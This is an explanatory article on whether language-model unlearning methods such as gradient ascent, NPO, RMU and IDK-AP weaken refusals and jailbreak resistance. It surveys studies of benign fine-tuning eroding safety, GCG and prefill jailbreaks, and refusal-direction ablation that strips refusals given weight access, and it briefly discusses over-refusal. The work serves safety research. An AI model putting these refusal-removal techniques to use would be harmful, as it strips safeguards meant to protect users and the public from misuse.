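# Loss of Refusals and Jailbreak Resistance After Language Model Unlearning

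## What unlearning changes in a model and what safety training put there

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, that data may be private facts about a person, the text of a copyrighted book, or hazardous knowledge such as how to make a virus more transmissible. Privacy law first motivated the field, because European and Californian rules let people demand the deletion of their data. Interest in hazardous knowledge came later. Most chat models have also gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning changes the same weights that safety training changed, and it may weaken the effects of that training.

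*LLM GAT*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers 64 altered copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that refuses most openly harmful requests. Researchers fine-tuned the copies with eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of dual-use biology. They wanted the copies to be unable to answer questions about bioweapons correctly, but to keep their capabilities on all other tasks. These goals don't cover whether a copy should still refuse harmful requests unrelated to biology, such as a request for a phishing email that imitates a bank. The original model would very probably decline that request, but the second goal only protects the copy's ability to write a persuasive email.

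Let $\theta_0$ be the model's weights before unlearning and $\theta_u$ its weights afterwards. The question is whether the model with weights $\theta_u$ refuses harmful requests outside the forgotten subject as often as the model with weights $\theta_0$ did. It covers both plain requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model answer what it would otherwise refuse. It excludes requests about the forgotten subject, where a lost refusal may do little harm if the model no longer has the knowledge to answer.

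Most of the debate about unlearning and safety is about whether an attacker can recover the forgotten knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the supposedly removed knowledge from several unlearned models, and Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)*, start from the premise that current techniques consistently fail to remove it. Whether a model still refuses harmful requests is a separate question. A model might permanently lose its knowledge of virology but agree to write a phishing email, or it might refuse to write the email but regain the virology after a little more fine-tuning. The two also need different tests. Łucki and colleagues took whichever of the options A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer, so that a refusal could not hide knowledge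 the model still had, which means their test cannot detect a loss of refusals.

The distinction also limits a common argument for unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against misuse and present unlearning as a second safeguard, since a jailbroken model cannot pass on knowledge it lacks. That argument works for bioweapons, but the model has no second safeguard against writing the phishing email, so it will write the email if it loses the refusal.

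### How safety training produces refusals

Pretraining on internet text leaves a language model able to produce a great deal of harmful material. Safety training comes afterwards. In its simplest form, developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and fine-tune the model to produce the refusals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, write the loss as

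$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_s)\sim H}\big[\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y_s$ a refusal, $y$ a helpful answer, $H$ the set of harmful requests with their refusals, and $B$ a set of harmless requests with helpful answers. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the text $y$ after $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the refusals. The second term is included because a model trained on refusals alone may begin to reject harmless questions too. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), pairs each refusal with a harmful answer to the same request and raises the refusal's probability relative to the answer's.

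Safety training can teach a model to refuse while leaving its ability to write harmful answers largely intact. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on refusals for 100 harmful requests, the share of plain harmful requests that it answered fell from 63% to 25%. But the perplexity of the harmful answers, a measure of how improbable the model finds them, rose only from 1.96 to 2.12, where 1 is the minimum. When the experimenters supplied the first words of a harmful reply, the model continued with harmful text 86% of the time, against 96% for a comparison model without the refusals. This training was light, though, and a strong setting of DPO in the same experiments cut the share of harmful continuations to zero.

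Refusal is a learned behaviour, and later training can accidentally remove it. Fine-tuning on harmless data is sometimes enough. Interpretability research has also traced refusal to a single direction in a model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. These findings don't establish what an unlearning update does, but they make it reasonable to worry that one could weaken refusals.

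### The losses that unlearning methods minimise

The unlearning methods discussed here are themselves forms of fine-tuning. They share a template:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_F) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_R).$$

The forget set $D_F$ contains the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence unlearning should remove. The retain set $D_R$ contains texts used to preserve the model's other behaviour, and $\lambda \ge 0$ controls how strongly to preserve it. The optimiser starts from $\theta_0$ and adjusts the model's weights to make the sum small.

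The choice of retain set can affect whether a model keeps its refusals. To remove hazardous biology knowledge, Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Wikipedia articles don't contain requests for phishing emails followed by refusals, so if the update damages such refusals, no term in the loss penalizes the damage. The refusals may still survive if the update is narrow enough not to affect them.

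Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest of the forget losses. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, simply negated the ordinary training objective. For a forget-set text $z$ made of tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$ (words or pieces of words), with $z_{<t}$ for everything before the $t$-th token, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_F}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})\Big].$$

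Gradient ascent unlearns a text by training the model to lower the logarithm of the text's probability. Jang and colleagues reported that unlearning small batches of text this way did little or no damage to general ability, but they worked on GPT-Neo, a family of pretrained models with no safety training to lose. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, gradient ascent can keep lowering it indefinitely. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent to a Llama-2 chat model and found that its general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its replies turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

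GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds a retain term. *LLM GAT* credits it to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, and *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes it as ascent on the forget data and descent on the retain data. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$ that gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

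The first half is still unbounded. The second half pulls against it, though only on text that resembles the retain set.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, deals with the unbounded half directly. Zhang and colleagues started from DPO, threw away the preferred answer, and kept the forget-set answer as the dispreferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

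The fraction compares the answer's present probability with its probability under the original model, and $\beta>0$ controls how soon the push fades. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^\beta},$$

which equals 1 at the start. With $\beta=1$, once an answer has become a hundred times less probable than it was, $W$ is about 0.02 and the example has almost stopped pushing. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In a simplified setting Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point only logarithmically with the number of steps, where gradient ascent drifts linearly. A retain term is optional, and they found that it helped. What NPO does not specify, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts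 from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out, is what the model should answer instead.

RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the hidden states and ignores the output probabilities. Li and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_F}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_\theta(z_t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_R}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_\theta(z_t) - h_{\theta_0}(z_t)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

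Here $h_\theta(z_t)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer when the model reads token $z_t$, and $h_{\theta_0}(z_t)$ is the hidden state at that layer in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed for the whole run, and the number $c$ scales it up. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is squared distance. The first term drives the hidden state towards the large, meaningless vector $cu$ on hazardous text, while the second keeps it close to its original value on retain-set text. Only three layers change. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* gives the intuition that the change adds a lot of junk to the model's hidden states in hazardous contexts and otherwise does nothing. Dang, Pham and colleagues show theoretically that the misdirection lowers the model's confidence in each token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies.

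RMU does well on its own measures. Li and colleagues applied it to Yi-34B-Chat, and accuracy on their multiple-choice biosecurity questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, and a score for conversational quality barely changed. None of these scores measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a model could match them all and still write phishing emails when asked.

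IDK-AP does specify what the model should say. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, collected 100 stock replies along the lines of "I don't know", a set written $D_{\text{IDK}}$ here, and trained the model to give one of them, $y'$, to every forget-set question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK-AP}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F,\;y'\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R,\;y'\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

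where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ and $\beta>0$ again sets how sharply the term responds. The second expectation is the answer-preservation term, the "AP" in the name. It makes the real answer $y$ to a retain-set question more probable and the stock reply less probable. Without it the habit of pleading ignorance spreads. When Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, training on "I don't know" with an ordinary retain loss left a usefulness score of zero on questions about other people. With answer preservation the score was 0.53, against 0.61 for the original model.

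This second term could weaken refusals, because it trains the model against declining to answer. The stock replies admit ignorance rather than refuse on safety grounds, and the retain questions are harmless. The effect may therefore be limited to the replies and questions Yuan and colleagues used, but we can't tell from the formula alone.

### Refusing, complying and breaking down

An unlearned model can respond to a harmful request by refusing in coherent language, complying with a usable harmful answer, or producing broken output, which is repetitive or meaningless text. The post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports all three in a small experiment on copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. Given requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, a copy unlearned with a variant of RMU refused nearly all of them, the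 IDK-AP copy complied with most, and two copies unlearned with NPO methods were too incoherent for a sensible measurement of refusal.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, whether plain or in a jailbreak, that get a harmful answer. The two rates add up to about 100% when a model's output is coherent, but not once its output breaks down. In this invented tally, each model receives the same 100 harmful requests.

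| Model | Refuses | Complies | Broken output | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Unlearned A | 50 | 3 | 47 | 50% | 3% |
| Unlearned B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Unlearned C | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 25% |

A and B have the same refusal rate, but A gives a slightly smaller amount of harmful help than the original model, while B gives ten times as much as the original. C refuses more often than A but is more dangerous. A study that reported only refusal rates would rank the models' safety incorrectly, as would a program that searched replies for phrases like "I cannot" and counted all other replies as compliance.

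A can't be relied on to be safe either, because broken output can be temporary. In the same post, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised a GradDiff copy's MMLU score from chance level (24.9%) to 54.7%. If A became fluent again, its 47 broken replies might turn into refusals or harmful answers, and the tally can't be used to predict which.

Broken output is also easy to miss. Yuan and colleagues show a reply from a GradDiff-type model that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeats the word "work" over and over. The reply gets a perfect score on a standard word-overlap metric. Forced-choice accuracy can't detect the problem because the model writes no text, and one of the two incoherent NPO copies still scored 54.6% on MMLU. Sometimes the refusal itself is incoherent. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* lists "gibberish refusals", which count as broken output under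 the definitions here, among the faults that its method removes.

Attack success rates depend on a judgement of which answers are harmful. In their jailbreak experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% for this, so differences of a few points mean little. The rate also depends heavily on the attack. Their copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no added defence answered 20% of plain harmful requests, 65% of those in hand-written jailbreaks, and 91% when the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply. After unlearning, a model could therefore still refuse plain requests but be much easier to jailbreak.

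Models can also err in the opposite direction by over-refusing, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 such requests. The strong DPO setting brought the Llama model's attack success rate on plain requests to zero, but over-refusal rose from 4% to 35.6%. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, and unlearning that trains a model to answer "I don't know" can push it in that direction.

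In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) report an XSTest figure beside refusal rates for seven kinds of harmful or sensitive request. Before any unlearning, their Mistral model refused every toxicity prompt but only 28% of the privacy prompts. A refusal rate measured only after unlearning is therefore close to useless, because 28% could mean a collapse or no change at all, depending on the kind of request.

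## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals, and how far the finding carries over

Researchers have measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals far more often than they have measured the effect of unlearning. Most of this work concerns benign fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model further on harmless data without intending to change its safety behaviour, as when a school turns a chat model into a homework tutor. The unlearning methods described above are also forms of fine-tuning, so these results give a first estimate of the damage to expect from unlearning.

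In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid interface, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They trained both models for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the attack success rates below are the share of replies that scored 5.

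| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instruction placed at the start of a conversation. Qi and colleagues kept that prompt the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increases. Ordinary fine-tuning removed only some refusals, whereas training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more affected than others. Mixing between 250 and 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8%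 to around 20%, still several times the original 5.5%.

### Newer models and the conditions that matter

Later measurements range from no loss to a substantial one, even for the same starting model. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on a cleaned version of Alpaca. A judge model then scored their replies to AdvBench from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), and the averages were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00. In a smaller run with Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after it. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although harmful data did more damage. Both papers used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional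 ones, so the training method alone doesn't determine the result.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that better training settings can reduce the safety lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with standard settings and measured an attack success rate of 15.96%. They then tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and the number of examples averaged for each update. The attack success rate fell to 4.62%. The model's instruction-following score also rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the improvement in safety didn't come simply from learning less. On Alpaca, the same kind of search reduced the attack success rate from 18.46% to 8.08%. These results are the best evidence against the view that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety", which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) take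 as their starting point in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*.

The gap was larger on newer models. Qwen2.5-3B answered 63.46% of AdvBench requests after standard fine-tuning on Dolly and 13.27% with tuned settings. For Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the figures were 49.04% and 18.27%. Kim and colleagues do not report rates for these models before fine-tuning, so the total loss of refusals is unknown. But both copies of each model started from the same weights and were trained on the same data, so the settings must account for most of the gap between them.

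Tuning helped much less against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the tuned Llama model still gave harmful answers to 48.85%, compared with 57.50% under standard settings. Without a figure for the original model, we can't tell how many of those jailbreaks already worked. The Llama results on Dolly and Alpaca were scored by searching for stock refusal phrases, a method that would have counted broken output as harmful.

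The learning rate has the most consistent effect of any setting. Qi and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness climbed to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded $5\times10^{-5}$, although that experiment used harmless examples specially selected for the damage they do. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the most extreme figure in this literature, a rise in jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87.12%. It used similarly selected examples, so the figure is weak evidence about fine-tuning on unselected data.

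The number of training steps has a less predictable effect. Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs didn't necessarily increase harmfulness, and suggested that an overfitted model may also become worse at writing harmful answers. Kim and colleagues found that the effect depends on the learning rate. At a high rate, the damage came early and persisted. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly or Alpaca for five epochs. Harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its new level.

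Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama copies fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. The data and settings were identical, so a difference of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. However, the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to the plain pretrained versions. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, part of the increase may come from models learning to follow instructions, with few trained refusals to lose.

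The content of the training data also matters. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on ORCA, another instruction dataset, and measured attack success rates of 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, compared with 15.96% for Dolly on the same measure. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human-written answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had generated itself. Training the model on its own answers raised its harmfulness far less, and after one epoch on Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before. Training changed the weights with either set of answers, so the damage seems to depend on how far the new answers are from what the model would have written.

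Wang and colleagues found that harmless data can make a model considerably less safe if the training replaces refusals with answers. Ordinary Alpaca examples rarely ask for anything that the model would refuse. When the researchers instead trained the three models to answer harmless requests that they tended to refuse, the models' AdvBench scores rose to between 2.08 and 2.82. The size of the effect varied greatly with the form of the examples, and sometimes the model learned to answer them without becoming much less safe elsewhere.

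Finally, the prompt format used in a test can hide the damage. Chat models expect a prompt template, which places fixed markers and sometimes instructions around the user's message. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K with one template, then tested it with the same template or a different one. Their DirectHarm4 benchmark has 400 plain harmful requests of kinds that fine-tuned models often answer. They also tested jailbreaks from GCG, an attack that uses an optimiser to find strings of characters that make a model comply. The safety prompt in this table is a system prompt telling the model to be helpful but safe.

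| Template in fine-tuning | Template in testing | Plain requests | GCG jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Chat | 2.75% | 4.00% |
| Chat | Chat | 11.00% | 36.67% |
| Plain text | Chat | 7.83% | 26.67% |
| No fine-tuning | Chat with safety prompt | 0% | 2.00% |
| Chat | Chat with safety prompt | 1.08% | 15.00% |

Models lost the most safety when they were trained and tested with the same template. When Lyu and colleagues used the safety prompt in both training and testing, the attack success rate on plain requests rose from 0% to 18.08%. When they used it only in testing, the rate reached 1.08%, but that model's refusals had also weakened, since its rate under GCG rose from 2% to 15%. The measured loss also depended on the benchmark. With the chat template in both training and testing, the rate on AdvBench rose only from 0.19% to 0.26%, so a study that used only AdvBench would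 have missed the loss.

### Models specialised in science

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that other developers had already fine-tuned for science. Its 3,000 harmful requests require scientific knowledge and are divided equally among chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. GPT-5 judged whether each reply violated a safety policy. BioMistral-7B-SLERP, a biomedical model, gave violating replies to 91.5% of the requests. The rates for the other five ranged from 59.3% for ChemDFM, a chemistry model, to 75.2% for Med-LLaMA3-8B, a medical model.

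Jiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons for these very high rates. Further training on scientific text may have eroded the original model's refusals, and they give BioMistral as an example. Or the developers may have started from a pretrained model without safety training and then added too little, as they suggest for Med-LLaMA. In that case, there were hardly any refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Telling the two apart would require testing the exact model from which each specialised model started, and the paper doesn't report those scores.

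Comparisons with other models can't establish whether fine-tuning weakened refusals, since the models also differ in size, knowledge and the amount of safety training. Among the general-purpose models in the same study, GPT-5 had a violation rate of 20.4%, Gemma-3-27B 80.3% and Grok-3 84.0%, so a model can reach 70% or 80% without specialising in science. The closest pair is ShiningValiant2, built on Llama-3.1-70B, at 71.8%, and the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B, at 54.5%. ShiningValiant2's higher rate is consistent with fine-tuning having weakened refusals, but Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1, and its developers may have changed its safety training.

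Another difficulty is that the benchmark favours requests that small models tend to answer. Jiang and colleagues tried candidate requests on three general-purpose models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters and aimed to exclude those that drew no harmful answer from any of them. Four of the six specialised models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they might have scored badly even without fine-tuning. SoSBench shows that these models are unsafe to release without other safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence about whether fine-tuning made them unsafe.

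### Where unlearning differs from fine-tuning

The controlled experiments show that harmless training can weaken refusals, although the effect can be close to zero under favourable conditions. Unlearning differs from that training in its loss function, its data and often the weights it changes. The predictions below are inferred from the fine-tuning experiments, none of which involved unlearning.

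The retain loss is the part of unlearning most like ordinary fine-tuning. In GradDiff, the retain term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss multiplied by $\lambda$, so a GradDiff run includes benign fine-tuning. It should therefore cause some loss of refusals, with the amount depending on the learning rate and on who wrote the retain answers. If the result from Fraser and colleagues carries over, retain answers that the model generated itself should do less damage than answers written by people. RMU's retain term only trains the model to reproduce its original hidden states. The term is zero at the start of the run and has an effect only after the forget loss has changed the weights. It never trains the model towards new answers, so it should cause less loss of refusals than GradDiff's retain term.

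IDK-AP's effect on refusals is harder to predict. Training on "I don't know" answers might make the model decline more often in general, but the answer-preservation term resembles the training in which Wang and colleagues replaced refusals with answers. The resemblance is imperfect because the original model would have answered most of the retain questions anyway. Still, the IDK-AP copy in the small Llama-3 experiment described earlier complied with most AdvBench requests, which is easier to explain if the answer-preservation term had the stronger effect.

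The forget loss is the largest difference, because it pushes the model away from a text, whereas fine-tuning pulls it towards one. A little calculus shows why this matters. Let $p$ be the probability of the next token in a training text, and let $s$ be the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s} = 1-p.$$

Fine-tuning increases $\log p$ and gradient ascent decreases it, and both push on the logit with strength $1-p$. If $p$ starts at 0.5, the push shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 as fine-tuning raises $p$ to 0.99, but grows from 0.5 to 0.99 as gradient ascent lowers $p$ to 0.01. Fine-tuning therefore weakens as it succeeds, while gradient ascent keeps changing the weights until someone stops it. NPO avoids this with its fading factor $W$.

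Large weight changes can remove refusals even when the changes are random. Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights and found that refusals disappeared at a noise level where the model's usefulness was declining only slowly. They also found that attack success tended to rise with the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones. Gradient ascent and GradDiff should therefore cause more loss of refusals than fine-tuning does, with NPO somewhere in between. Developers could miss this loss if they stop an unlearning run only when general ability begins to suffer, because the refusals may already be gone by then.

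We might also expect less damage from the forget loss. The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals disappear mostly because training replaces them with answers, and pushing a model away from biology papers doesn't train it to answer anything. The refusals that do disappear may be replaced by broken output instead of harmful help, especially after gradient ascent. Because of this difference, we should expect lower refusal rates from the unbounded methods, but not necessarily higher attack success rates.

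The data often differ in format as well. RMU uses biology papers and Wikipedia articles rather than conversations. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, training in plain text raised the success rate of harmful requests made in chat without a jailbreak from 2.75% to 7.83%, while training in the chat template raised it to 11.00%. Raw documents should therefore weaken refusals less than chats do. The effect might be even smaller than the plain-text result suggests, because that data still consisted of questions and answers. Plain text protects less against jailbreaks, since GCG's success rate against the plain-text model still rose from 4% to 26.67%. Unlearning methods that use question-answer pairs in the model's own chat template don't get this protection.

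The last difference is how much of the model changes. RMU updates only three layers, while ordinary fine-tuning often updates all of them. The nearest evidence comes from LoRA, which limits how the weights can change but doesn't confine the change to a few layers. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Dolly, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.72% with LoRA and 15.96% with standard training of all the weights. This suggests that smaller updates do less damage, but *RefusalGuard* found substantial losses with LoRA, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning often compromises safety even with such methods. Changing three layers should on average do less damage than changing all of them, but it could do a great deal if refusals depend on those three. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work that locates safety behaviour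 in sparse regions of the weights, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss to a disrupted routing mechanism. The location of an update may therefore matter more than its size.

If these inferences are right, GradDiff on question-answer pairs in chat format should remove the most refusals, and RMU on raw documents should remove the fewest. The prediction for RMU is less certain because it depends on which layers the method changes.

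## Refusal rates measured on models after knowledge removal

The most direct way to test whether unlearning weakens refusals is to give a model the same harmful requests before and after unlearning. Few researchers have done this with models that unlearned ordinary knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of models that unlearned hazardous biology. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested six copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses almost every openly harmful request. The results ranged from no loss of refusals to a total loss. Jiang and colleagues tested two models that normally comply with most of the requests in their benchmark, and found almost no change outside biology.

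### Six unlearned copies of one model

One author carried out the LessWrong study during a short project programme at BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. The study was mainly meant to find out whether the forgotten biology could be recovered. The author also considered refusals because they might mask knowledge a model still had. The study used six existing copies. The RMU copy came from the company Scale AI, and the other five came from the research group OPTML. All six had unlearned the biology part of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark by Li and colleagues. Two of them used ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), which adds a penalty intended to keep later fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge.

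| Copy | Refusal rate on AdvBench | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 73.2% | not given |
| ILU-RMU | 98% | 34.0% | 65.3% |
| RMU | below 98%, no figure | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| IDK-AP | 0% | 35.2% | 47.3% |
| NPO | too incoherent to score | 26.8% | 54.6% |
| NPO-ILU | too incoherent to score | 27.2% | 54.7% |
| GradDiff | too incoherent to score | 26.4% | 24.9% |

The IDK-AP copy stopped refusing harmful requests entirely. According to the author, it complied with most of them, so broken output can't account for most of the loss. Sampling error can't explain it either. The post doesn't give the number of requests, but even if there were only 50, zero refusals would put the true refusal rate below about 6% with 95% confidence.

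The cause is much less clear. This copy scored 15 points lower on MMLU than the RMU copy and kept slightly more of its biology knowledge than any of the others, so the update did a lot of damage without removing that knowledge especially well. The answer-preservation term may have removed the refusals, since it trains the model against declining to answer. But a large, poorly targeted change to the weights might have removed them on its own, as random noise did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. The post doesn't include a run of IDK-AP with the same settings but without answer preservation, which would help to separate these explanations.

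The IDK-AP result is dramatic, but a developer would probably reject this copy for its low MMLU score before testing its refusals. The RMU and ILU-RMU copies are more realistic candidates for release because they kept most of their general ability. ILU-RMU refused as often as the original model. RMU refused less often, but the post doesn't report how much less, or whether harmful answers or broken output replaced the missing refusals. This is the study's most important gap. A fall to 50% would show that a copy can lose half its refusals and still have a respectable MMLU score, though a fall to 95% would hardly matter.

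We also can't attribute the difference between these two copies to ILU, because they came from different developers, who may have chosen different learning rates, layers or numbers of training steps. A fair comparison would train both copies with the same setup, one with the penalty and one without.

The ILU-RMU result is encouraging, but the two identical percentages are less precise than they look. With 50 requests, 98% would mean that the model failed to refuse one, and its true refusal rate could be as low as 89%. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 93% would require about 270 requests per model.

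The three copies that wrote incoherent text have no usable refusal rates, because we can't tell whether a model refuses unless it writes coherent sentences. The prediction about GradDiff from the fine-tuning evidence therefore remains untested. The incoherence of the two NPO copies did not show up in their MMLU scores, which were both about 7 points higher than the IDK-AP copy's.

Even the better copies weren't fully coherent when they discussed biology. The author read explanations for questions that the copies answered correctly both before and after an attempt to recover their knowledge. In the RMU copy, 37% of these explanations contradicted the chosen answer or made no sense, compared with 30% in the ILU-RMU copy and about 6.7% in the original model. These samples were small and don't measure the copies' writing on other subjects, but they show that a copy can score above 60% on MMLU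 and still write a good deal of nonsense about the forgotten subject.

### Testing whether refusals still work in the usual way

The author also examined how the copies refused. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that controls refusal and $h$ is a hidden state, the model can be made to run with

$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r$$

in place of $h$. This operation, called directional ablation, removes the part of $h$ that lies along $r$ and leaves the rest alone. If refusals depend on $r$, the model should stop refusing.

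"Loss of Refusals and Jailbreak Resistance After Language Model Unlearning" used one group of AdvBench requests to find a refusal direction in each copy and a separate group to test it. As controls, it also ablated random directions and a matched direction constructed by the same procedure. Only ILU-RMU gave a clean result, with its refusal rate falling from 98% to 0% when the refusal direction was ablated. Its refusals had therefore survived unlearning in much the same form as in an ordinary chat model, and someone with access to the weights could remove them in the same way.

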